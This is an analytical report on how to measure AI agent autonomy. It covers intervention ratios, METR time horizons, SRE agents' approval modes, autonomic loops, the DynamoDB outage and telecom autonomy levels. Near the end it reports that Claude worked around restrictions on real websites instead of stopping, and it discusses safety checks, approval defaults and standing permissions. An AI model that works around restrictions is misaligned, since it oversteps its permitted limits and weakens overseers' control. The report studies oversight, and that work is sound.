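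Sampling by tool call also gives the most weight to the busiest deployments. For example, nine deployments might each make 100 calls a day, with a person approving every call, while a tenth, a coding agent, makes 9,100 calls a day with no human involvement. A person then approves 900 of the 10,000 calls. A random sample of calls would put human involvement at about 9%, although a person approves every call in nine of the ten deployments. If a person approved only the coding agent's calls, the error would be just as large in the other direction.

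Anthropic points out that something similar affects the real data. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and coding involves long runs of small edits. The sample shows reasonably well how much agents do under various conditions, but it poorly represents a typical company's agent. Measuring that would require calculating a figure for each deployment and then averaging those figures.

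Newer usage studies draw on the same coding product. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to study how well people without formal coding experience can direct an agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines activity data from Claude Code with productivity figures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Jellyfish doesn't make the model, so its study provides an outside check, and linking the two sources allows it to compare long unattended turns with the work they produced. Results for support or purchasing agents could be quite different.

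### Three formulas

A company with its own logs can measure autonomy better than any of these studies, provided it decides what to count. Two measures with the same name can count different things. GitKraken, a software vendor, and VirtusLab, a consultancy, each have an *Agent Autonomy Score*. GitKraken's rates how often a developer runs AI sessions with ten or more tool calls, while VirtusLab's is the percentage of tasks that finish without human intervention. A developer who approved forty tool calls one at a time would raise GitKraken's score and lower VirtusLab's.

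Three simple ratios cover most of what people seem to mean:

- Intervention rate = human interventions ÷ tasks attempted
- Share of actions without human involvement = actions that no person approved, directed or changed ÷ all actions
- Unaided completion rate = tasks completed correctly without any intervention ÷ tasks attempted

An intervention here is any human input between the start and end of a task, whether an approval, an answer or a correction. *HERA* (2026), a study of an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices, applies a similarly strict rule. Once the operator has granted the agent autonomy, every message from the operator counts, however minor, except one the operator resends after an outage. This strictness is useful because people tend to leave minor help out of the count. The study also separates the time the agent spends working from the time it spends waiting for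 the operator. Otherwise, an agent that waited all night for an answer would seem to have run autonomously for a long time.

*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, separates one-time work that builds up the system from oversight that recurs on every run. At the retailer, an engineer might teach the support agent once to ask for a photo of any broken item, while someone has to approve a $180 refund every time. Counting both together would make the agent look unusually dependent on people in its first month. But a retailer keeps changing its suppliers, products and policies, so it may always need new one-time fixes. It should report them separately rather than leave them out.

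In a hypothetical week, the retailer's support agent handles 1,000 refund claims, taking five actions on each. Staff approve one action, the payment, in each of 100 large claims. The agent settles the other 900 claims alone, but auditors later find that it got 60 of them wrong. The retailer's coding agent takes on 20 tasks, with 200 actions in each. Engineers intervene 30 times across 16 of the tasks, directing one action each time. The agent completes the other four tasks alone and correctly.

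| | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 20 |
| Actions | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Interventions | 100 | 30 |
| Intervention rate | 0.1 per task | 1.5 per task |
| Share of actions without human involvement | 98% | 99.25% |
| Unaided completion rate | 84% | 20% |

The coding agent is slightly more autonomous by share of actions but far less autonomous by unaided completion, since it needed help with four tasks out of five. Both results are correct, and they differ because its tasks are so long that 30 interventions are a tiny share of its 4,000 actions. The intervention rate also depends on whether the retailer divides by tasks or by actions. The coding agent has the higher rate per task, but per 100 actions it needs only 0.75 interventions, while the support agent needs 2.

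*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents in chemistry, proposes another denominator. It divides the number of points where a person must take part by the number of consequential decisions, so routine lookups don't dilute the result. If each refund is one consequential decision, the support agent scores 10%. The coding agent scores zero because no rule requires a person to take part, even though engineers helped with most of its tasks. This rate therefore measures how much autonomy an agent is allowed, while the intervention rate measures how much it has in operation.

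Several ratios can also be combined into a single score. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, combines how often an agent takes the initiative with how often it consults an outside decision-maker. Users choose the weights, and according to the framework, the score doesn't measure intelligence or the quality of decisions. But the choice of weights could decide which of two agents like the retailer's scores higher, so it seems wiser to keep the ratios separate.

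Unaided completion is the closest of the three formulas to what most people want to know, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to check whether the work was right. If the retailer had skipped its audit, the support agent would have scored 90% instead of 84%, with no sign of a problem in the logs.

The formulas also work for software with no AI, such as the storage rule, which takes 100% of its actions without human involvement every week.

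### Why task length is a different measure

The best-known number in discussions of AI autonomy is the time horizon, which is calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

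METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had warned earlier in the year that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous tasks, and the update added much longer ones. It also added tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

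A time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the hours a person would need to complete it. METR states on its website that a time horizon of a week doesn't mean the model works alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models had trouble making out what was on the screen.

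Anthropic set the two kinds of measurement side by side in its February study. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile for a Claude Code turn was about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two are not directly comparable, because the horizon measures task difficulty and turn length measures elapsed time, but it still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. The gap between the two figures adds little support for that conclusion, since a fast agent could finish five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already do more than users let them.

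Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks agents can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length estimated from benchmarks is 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. If that holds up, a company that used benchmark estimates to decide how much to delegate could greatly overestimate what its agents can do. Anthropic and Naam could still both be right, because users may hold agents back on easy work while benchmarks overstate what agents can do on messy work.

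Some of the confusion comes from how autonomy is defined. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures autonomy as the most complex task an agent can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate, which this report calls capability. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a reader who sees a high "autonomy" score should check whether anyone observed the agent in use.

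Capability affects autonomy, but either can change without the other. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, if the retailer replaced the support agent's model with one that had a time horizon ten times longer, staff would still have to approve every refund above $100. If it kept the old model and raised the limit to $500, the agent would refund the $180 coffee machine without approval, and its score on METR's tasks would not change.

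## How operations loops and policy-driven remediation act without people

The retailer's server loop and storage rule act without waiting for a person, though neither contains an AI model. Engineers have designed software like this for decades. In 2001 IBM named the idea autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. The company feared that corporate computer systems would soon be too complex for even skilled staff to install and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Kephart and Chess proposed that administrators set goals and let the systems manage themselves. Huebscher and McCann, in a later survey, described the aim as decreasing human involvement.

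### One cycle of the loop

Kephart and Chess pair each server, database or other managed resource with a program called an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the resource, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge.

Suppose each of the retailer's servers can handle 200 requests a second, but the engineers want each to run at about 120 to leave room for surges. Ten servers are running when a promotional email raises traffic to 1,800 requests a second, and one server crashes.

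- **Monitor:** The server loop collects figures every 30 seconds. Nine servers respond, each handling 200 requests a second. The tenth has failed three checks in a row.
- **Analyse:** At 120 requests each, 1,800 requests need 15 servers. Nine are working, so the shop is six short.
- **Plan:** The loop will restart the crashed server and start five new ones. That makes 15, which is below the engineers' ceiling of 20.
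- **Execute:** The loop sends the commands to the company that rents out the servers.

The knowledge consists of the target, the ceiling and a record of what the loop has already ordered. Without that record, the loop would order six more servers 30 seconds later, when the first six are still starting up and monitoring again finds only nine at work. A few minutes later, 15 servers are each handling 120 requests a second.

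Nobody took part in this cycle, but engineers had chosen the target of 120 requests a second per server, the limit of 20 servers and the rule that three failed checks lead to a restart. They can also work out what the loop will do in conditions that haven't occurred yet. At 3,000 requests a second, it would calculate that it needs 25 servers but stop at 20.

### Restoring a declared state

Kubernetes applies the same idea to a written declaration, such as the retailer's requirement that forty copies of version 12 of its checkout program be running. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare the declaration with what is running. If a server fails and takes down six copies, a controller detects the shortfall and requests six replacements. A scheduler assigns each replacement to a server with enough free memory, and software on that server starts it. Because a controller responds only to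 the difference between the declared and actual counts, it can crash, miss an hour of events, restart and continue from a new count.

Releasing new software works the same way. An engineer changes "version 12" to "version 13", and Kubernetes replaces the copies a few at a time. If the new copies fail their health checks, the replacement stalls, but by default Kubernetes doesn't go back to version 12, and it doesn't diagnose the fault on its own. Kephart and Chess had imagined a system that would do both. In their example, an accounting system upgrades itself, detects faulty output and returns to its old version. It then works out from its log files which new module caused the fault and sends a report to a programmer.

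Kubernetes also overrides manual changes that conflict with the declaration. An engineer who stops a misbehaving copy by hand will soon see an identical one start in its place, and has to change the declaration instead. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error but to magnify any mistakes in the goals people set. If an engineer accidentally declares four copies of the checkout program instead of forty, Kubernetes shuts down 36 healthy copies, because four is a valid number. Someone stopping them one at a time would probably have noticed the mistake by the third or fourth.

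### Repairing a broken rule

The storage rule applies to a single setting. Suppose a marketing employee makes a folder of catalogue drafts public at 2:02 p.m. The cloud provider's record of the change triggers the check, which finds no exception for the folder and marks it as a violation.

The violation starts a repair script, which receives the folder's name and runs under an account with permission to change storage settings. The script blocks public access, and the check runs again to confirm the fix. If the script fails, perhaps because someone has removed the account's permission, it tries a few more times and then leaves the folder flagged for a person.

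In IBM's terms, this loop monitors, analyses and executes but does almost no planning, because an engineer chose the script when writing the rule. The repair is easy to reverse, but it may not undo the exposure. If the folder was open for three minutes, someone may have copied the drafts in that time.

### When a language model makes the diagnosis

Restarting a service doesn't fix a bug in its code. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. Someone has to find the bug and decide whether to restore the old version or write a fix. Cloud companies now sell AI agents for this work, which they call site reliability engineering (SRE).

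In such an agent, a language model analyses the problem and plans the response. Microsoft contrasts its Azure SRE Agent with scripts, which run the same action whatever the context. The agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a program in one case and giving it more servers in another. In Microsoft's example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports that a program is using 94% of its memory. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30, that nobody has released new code recently, and that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It recommends a restart, a person approves it, and memory use falls to 42%.

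A simple rule to restart the program at 90% would have done the same. The steady climb and the earlier incident also suggest a fault that slowly uses up memory, in which case the alert will return. The agent is more useful when the evidence points away from the usual remedy, for example if memory use had started climbing right after a release. But this flexibility makes it harder to predict than the server loop, because the retailer's engineers could list every command the agent is allowed to run but couldn't work out in advance which one it would choose.

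### What the agents may do alone

Azure SRE Agent and AWS's equivalent, Ops Agent (until recently called DevOps Agent), both investigate without approval. They differ mainly in whether a customer can also let them make changes without approval.

| Action | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate an incident | Alone | Alone |
| Change infrastructure | After approval in Review mode; alone in Autonomous mode | Only after approval |
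| Delete infrastructure | Never | Never, even with approval |

Permissions separately limit what an agent can do on its own. Azure's agent starts with read-only access, and the customer decides which resources it may change. Microsoft also blocks all agent commands to the store where customers keep passwords and keys. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent without the necessary permission must ask a person for temporary access.

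Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in live systems, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. The agent also has its own default, Review, but this applies only to plans and tasks that have no setting of their own. A retailer that accepted every default could therefore believe that the agent needed its approval to act, and then find that the agent had restarted its checkout program overnight. Review mode also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds separate controls.

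Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch an incident type to Autonomous if they always approve the recommendations for it. The number of cases matters more than the number of weeks. A failure that happens twice a month would give the retailer only one or two examples to judge by, and two examples might have the same cause.

Microsoft runs Azure SRE Agent on its own services and reports more than 1,300 deployed agents and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. This is heavy use, but the incident count doesn't separate repairs that a person approved from those the agents made alone, so it doesn't show how autonomous the agents are. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog, the agent can now work with other teams' agents and investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud.

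*Working with DevOps Agent* describes a stricter approach from AWS. An alert or a support ticket can start an investigation, which ends with a probable cause and a proposed repair. The agent then shows the exact operation, its target and how to undo it, and AWS states that nothing runs until a person approves.

Until 25 August 2026, the agent could not make such changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new ability three days later with two faults in a demonstration system. In the first, Takayama deleted a network rule that let a program reach its database. The agent worked out a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because the necessary command wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a missing network route had cut off a connection. The agent asked for approval and restored the route after Takayama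 gave it.

The standard permission set that AWS offers excludes little beyond identity and account management. But each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, so an agent approved to add a route can't use them to change a database.

Customers can also link products so that approval comes much later. AWS has published a way to pass the agent's repair plan to a coding agent, which changes the software and submits the change for review. Once a person approves it, the change is deployed automatically. This is prior approval, but the reviewer relies on an investigation done by software, like the employee who sees only one order when approving a refund.

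### How often the agents succeed

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on running systems. The researchers built 90 problems by breaking applications in controlled ways, from a wrong network port to a failing disk. They also added minor disturbances unrelated to the fault. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the application has recovered. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the language model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

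Clark and colleagues tested a specialised SRE agent and two coding agents with different models. The agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of failures and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. The highest repair rate exceeds the highest diagnosis rate, so the agent that achieved it must have repaired some failures without correctly diagnosing them. A retailer might accept that during an overnight outage, but it would be a poor basis for preventing the next failure. Results also differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so an agent that does well on application faults may do much worse on operating system faults.

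Unlike most researchers who run such tests, Tian and colleagues do not tell their agent that there is an incident to solve. The agent looks after a live application while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with roughly six active at once on average. Many start as plausible code changes that pass the automated tests, much like a bad release by the retailer's coding agent. The agent runs every two minutes, reads the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to act.

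An agent gets a third of the points for a fault if it connects the fault with the right alerts, another third if it also finds the cause, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. One attempt at a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole test environment, halves the score for the run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. A hypothetical agent that grouped the alerts correctly for 45 of 60 faults, found the cause of 25 of those and repaired four would score 41.1. The real agents often matched the alerts and found causes but rarely completed repairs.

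The low score is partly due to the time limit. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, so the agent has only a few turns to diagnose it and perhaps write, build and release new code. Tian and colleagues chose this schedule to stress agents, and it is much busier than a normal hour. Still, a shop's worst hour may be similar, with several failures at once and no one to say which alerts belong together. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks. Even if an agent handles single faults well, neither result supports letting it repair a live shop unsupervised.

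### Amazon's outage in October 2025

Software with no language model can also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automation cut customers off from DynamoDB, a widely used database service, at its data centres in Northern Virginia. Related problems continued for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of one program together deleted a valid address record, and it mentions no AI model.

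Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates a name into numerical addresses. AWS keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date with an automated process much like IBM's loop, divided between two kinds of program. A Planner monitors the machines that receive traffic and regularly writes a new plan for which addresses the name should point to. Three Enactors carry out the plans, and each can work without the others.

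Suppose the plans have numbers. The sequence was then roughly this:

1. One Enactor picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and began to apply it. Unusual delays forced it to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many more plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the newest, plan 140.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 140 with plan 100. Its check had passed long before and was now out of date.
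4. The other Enactor, having finished its work, deleted plans much older than 140. One of them was plan 100, which was now in use.

The deletion removed every address for the service, so programs that looked up DynamoDB got an empty answer. It also left the system in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not fix the error it had caused. AWS's engineers identified the address records as the source of the outage after 50 minutes and had restored them by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

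With three Enactors, one could fail without stopping updates. Retrying dealt with temporary delays, and deleting old plans kept them from accumulating. The check at the start was meant to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one, and it would usually have worked because applying a plan normally takes very little time. A check immediately before each write could have caught the old plan, and the clean-up could have skipped any plan in use.

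Other automated systems then made the recovery harder. The software that manages AWS's rental servers depends on DynamoDB to renew a short-term claim on each physical machine. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many claims at once that they expired before it could finish, and the retries piled up. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later in the morning, health checks removed working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached new servers. Engineers turned off that automatic response too.

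If the retailer had rented its servers there, its ten running servers would have stayed up, but its server loop could not have reliably added five more. The loop would have calculated the right number and sent the right commands, but many of those commands would have failed. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

### Ordinary automation or the beginning of something larger

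Kephart and Chess saw such loops as early parts of a much larger system. They expected software first to collect information, then to advise people, and finally, as trust grew, to make and act on lower-level decisions. People would make fewer decisions, mostly about larger matters. They imagined self-managing systems at every scale, from disk drives to "entire automated enterprises". Cloud agents have followed the first part of this path. AWS's agent moved from advice to approved action in 2026, and Microsoft's customers can now remove the approval step. Telecom operators have similar ambitions for their networks.

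The other view is that loops and rules are ordinary automation, because people have fixed every response in advance. This describes the storage rule well. The retailer could add a thousand similar rules, to renew security certificates or switch off forgotten servers, and none of them would choose a new supplier when the kettles turn out to be faulty. Kephart and Chess partly agree. They say low-level components often behave in limited, hard-coded ways, and expect higher-level systems to work from broad goals, negotiate with one another and settle the details as they go. A loop that counts servers does none of this, and adding more loops of the same kind wouldn't provide these abilities.

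But a fixed response can still have a result that nobody foresaw. AWS's engineers had written every step the Enactors could take, but nobody had decided that they should delete the live address record. Loops and rules can fairly be called ordinary automation, but that isn't a reason to supervise them less.

Loops become more relevant to autonomous organisations once a language model can plan, because the model can use the alerts, permissions and commands that engineers built for loops. It can also propose new loops. AWS gives the example of its agent recommending that a customer add an autoscaler, a loop that changes the number of running copies as demand changes. If an engineer at the retailer approved such a proposal on Monday, the new loop might change the number of copies 300 times by Friday, but the approval log would contain only one decision.

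## Whether partial deployments form a trajectory toward greater autonomy

Next year the retailer could raise the support agent's limit to $200, let the coding agent work overnight and allow an AI agent to adjust the server loop's targets. Each change would have its own reason, and nobody would have to decide that the business should largely run itself. The argument that changes like these still form a trajectory has four premises:

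1. Organisations give deployed systems more latitude over time.
2. The causes persist: growing trust, the cost of approval, product defaults and competition.
3. Separate systems become connected, so the increases add up.
4. Nothing reliably reverses the increases.

There is good evidence that agents are being given more autonomy in a few fields. It is much harder to tell whether these increases accumulate and whether organisations can reverse them. The argument that partial deployments form a trajectory toward greater autonomy depends on the answers to both questions.

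### Latitude in software and AI research

When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in a mode where software checks each action instead, unless someone has set a different default. The check is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

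Auto mode stayed optional for customers on the Enterprise plan. In August, Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic still described the switch as upcoming and promised to email their administrators beforehand.

Many users had stopped approving individual commands well before August. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any such command and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as running any Python program. The share with a standing permission was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would reach 100% by mid-2027, so the rise must slow at some point. A standing permission stays in place until somebody deletes it, so the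 share can keep rising even if people don't create new ones any faster.

Auto mode makes the agent more autonomous for users who used to approve every command, because software now does the approving. But it adds a check for users who had allowed any Python program, because it ignores permissions that broad while it is on. In Anthropic's tests, the software caught dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did, so the change may have made the agent both safer and more autonomous.

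OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March figure for the shorter tasks.

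These figures don't show whether researchers loosened any permissions. If the retailer's coding agent needed help with 16 of its 20 tasks in spring but only 10 in autumn, it would have operated more autonomously under the same rules. OpenAI's estimates also vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of AI models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company maintains that people remain central to AI development.

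Both examples concern software or AI research, where programs can check much of the work, and they come from companies that make the agents. Other businesses seem more cautious. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) describes a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. This fits the earlier finding that most surveyed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. But neither survey can show a trend, because each was conducted only once.

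### Telecom networks since 2020

Telecom operators have the longest record. In 2019 members of TM Forum, an industry association, began defining what makes a network autonomous, and since 2020 the association has surveyed operators about their progress. The table summarizes the six levels set out in *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), a report for TM Forum.

| Level | What the network's software does |
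|---|---|
| 0 (manual) | Helps people monitor the network |
| 1 (assisted) | Carries out specific, repetitive subtasks that people have configured |
| 2 (partial) | Runs operations loops for certain equipment under fixed rules |
| 3 (conditional) | Senses changes as they happen and adjusts some parts of the network under policies that people can reprogram |
| 4 (high) | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
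| 5 (full) | Runs operations loops across services, parts of the network and partners' networks, for the whole life of each service |

The retailer's server loop would be at about level 2, since it manages one kind of equipment by fixed rules.

Assessors usually score a single scenario rather than a whole network. A scenario is one job in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio equipment that connects phones. A questionnaire then covers five activities: setting the goal, noticing what is happening, analysing the cause, deciding what to do and doing it. itecspec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces a mobile-industry standard that assigns each task to people, the system or both. TM Forum's questionnaire draws on such standards and adds weights and detailed criteria to produce a score.

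Two networks with the same score can involve people in quite different ways. If all five activities had equal weight, an operator with four scores of 4 and one of 2 would average 3.6, whichever activity got the 2. If the 2 was for setting the goal, people mainly decide what the software should achieve and the software does the job, but if the 2 was for deciding what to do, people still take part in the decisions themselves.

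At level 4, the system handles everything except the goal, for which it shares responsibility with people, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). In June 2026 the Australian operator NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, earned a score of 4.0 for one scenario, in which certain weather causes the atmosphere to bend radio signals and degrade wireless broadband. NBN Co's system predicts the problem, finds the cause and applies a fix, which it can undo. Nobody intervenes in the standard flow, but the score doesn't show how often a case falls outside it or who handles those cases.

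The industry has repeatedly been too optimistic about when it would reach level 4. In 2020, about 40% of the operators surveyed saw a clear path to level 4 within four years. In 2024, only 5% claimed to have reached it, and Webb and Bushaus doubted even that figure, since some respondents may have been thinking of a single part of their network. At that point, 81% predicted they would reach level 4 by 2030.

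Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted fourteen operators that had also adopted a narrower target of reaching level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, later called the results "extraordinary" in a statement quoted in Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*.

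That may be fair for individual scenarios. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, and TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports more than 35 at an event in November. However, a validation confirms a score, and some of those scores are below 4.

Progress across whole companies is much slower. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* covers TM Forum's March 2026 survey, in which 21% of respondents put their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The survey had only 125 respondents, and many of the people answering change each year, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. The consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at level 0 or 1 and found that only 22% expected to reach level 4 by 2030.

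*Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, by Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum, reports a much faster rise. The average score of the scenarios that operators tested rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. But operators had also added new kinds of scenario. The 2024 trials mostly assessed fault management, which Bain says averages 2.7, while later assessments included energy saving, which averages 3.9. If ten operators scored 2.7 for fault management one year and ten others scored 3.9 for energy saving the next, the average would rise by 1.2 points even if no network had changed.

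The Thai operator AIS provides a better comparison because it tested the same scenario twice. Its validated score for faults in the radio network rose from 3.2 in October 2024 to 3.8 in November 2025.

Most of the scores Bain analysed are self-assessments. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing of China Telecom predicted that every operator would reach level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves without external review. TM Forum has since found its scoring tool too subjective and is revising it.

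Even with these doubts, operators have probably given their systems more latitude since 2020, when none of those surveyed reported level 3 and only 4% reported level 2. The change took much longer than they expected and depended heavily on the task. The average score is still only 1.9 for changes to network equipment and settings, which often involve several suppliers' systems.

### Whether the causes persist

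The time that approvals take is the most likely of the four causes to last. Suppose the retailer's coding agent asks for approval 40 times an hour and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each request, which adds up to 20 minutes. If a new model works three times as fast, the requests take up the engineer's whole hour. The retailer could hire more engineers, slow the agent down or stop requiring approval for most actions, and the last option is by far the cheapest. Faster agents therefore give companies a reason to allow more autonomy even if nobody trusts the agents more.

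Defaults last because most people never change them. They also let a vendor change how thousands of organisations work without any of them deciding to. But an administrator can also change the default for a whole organisation, towards more autonomy or less. Garner Health, a customer of Anthropic, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and a similar setting turns auto mode off. A vendor could return to manual approval just as quickly, though it would have to explain to customers why their agents now kept stopping for approval.

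Trust in an agent can fall as well as rise. A support agent that has handled 5,000 refunds well might lose a retailer's confidence in an afternoon if it pays a fraudster $90 two hundred times. The retailer would also have good reason to trust the agent less after changing its model or giving it a new kind of claim, because its record would come from a different system or different work.

The effect of competition is the hardest to judge. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These engineers may already have been more productive, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more sales, but managers at competing companies may act on the figure without waiting for a better study. In telecoms, China Mobile credits level 4 operations centres with reducing its back-office maintenance workforce by more than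 30%.

Competition also penalises expensive mistakes. Webb and Bushaus cite a network director at a British operator who said companies automate the radio network first because the risk is lower, and are more cautious with the core network, which carries everyone's calls and data. Qian asks what the point of a level 4 capability would be if it cost too much or nobody wanted to use it. In the Infosys survey, only 12% of companies were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Competition therefore probably encourages autonomy most where mistakes do little damage, and may discourage it elsewhere.

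### Whether the increases add up

Connecting systems can reduce human involvement even if nobody changes the existing limits. At present, the retailer's support staff pass on complaints about faults in the online shop, and an engineer turns the real faults into tasks for the coding agent. If the retailer let the support agent send those tasks directly, both agents would keep the same spending limits and approval requirements in their original jobs, but the support staff and the engineer would no longer take part in deciding what the shop's software should do.

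Some companies already have agents carry out longer chains of steps. Adobe's agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and people take part only at the end, when engineers review the finished changes.

Most systems are much harder to connect. In Webb and Bushaus's survey, 53% of respondents called integration across different parts of the network a serious challenge, the most common choice. TM Forum validates one scenario at a time, and people often still do the work between scenarios. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, an executive at Blue Planet, which sells network automation, argues that automating a single function isn't level 4.

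Smith at ISG Research draws a broader conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that software built around approvals, queues and manual decisions cannot support autonomy on a large scale, so companies have to redesign their processes from end to end. The telecom results fit this view fairly well, since operators have automated individual jobs to a high standard but most still rate their networks as a whole below level 3.

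Slow overall progress is weaker evidence against a trajectory toward greater autonomy than it may seem. Suppose a retailer handles each faulty kettle in five steps: it reads the complaint, pays the refund, arranges collection, tests the kettle and claims the cost from the supplier. The first four steps are automated, but a person approves every claim against the supplier. The retailer could improve those four steps for years, and a person would still take part in every case. If it then dropped the approval, the whole process would run without people.

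A company's autonomy could therefore look flat for a long time and then rise suddenly. Isolated deployments don't produce an autonomous business by themselves, as Smith says, but they can leave the company with very little to change when it makes the final decision.

### Limits, cancellations and withdrawals

In October 2026 Anthropic gave its systems less autonomy in one area while preparing to give them more in another. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Thirteen days later, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for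 individuals and teams.

The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a permission quickly, even one that its staff find useful. But it applied to Anthropic's own tests, where no customer depended on the result. In the terms used here, it reduced the model's agency more than its autonomy, because it restricted what the model could reach but did not require a person to approve anything.

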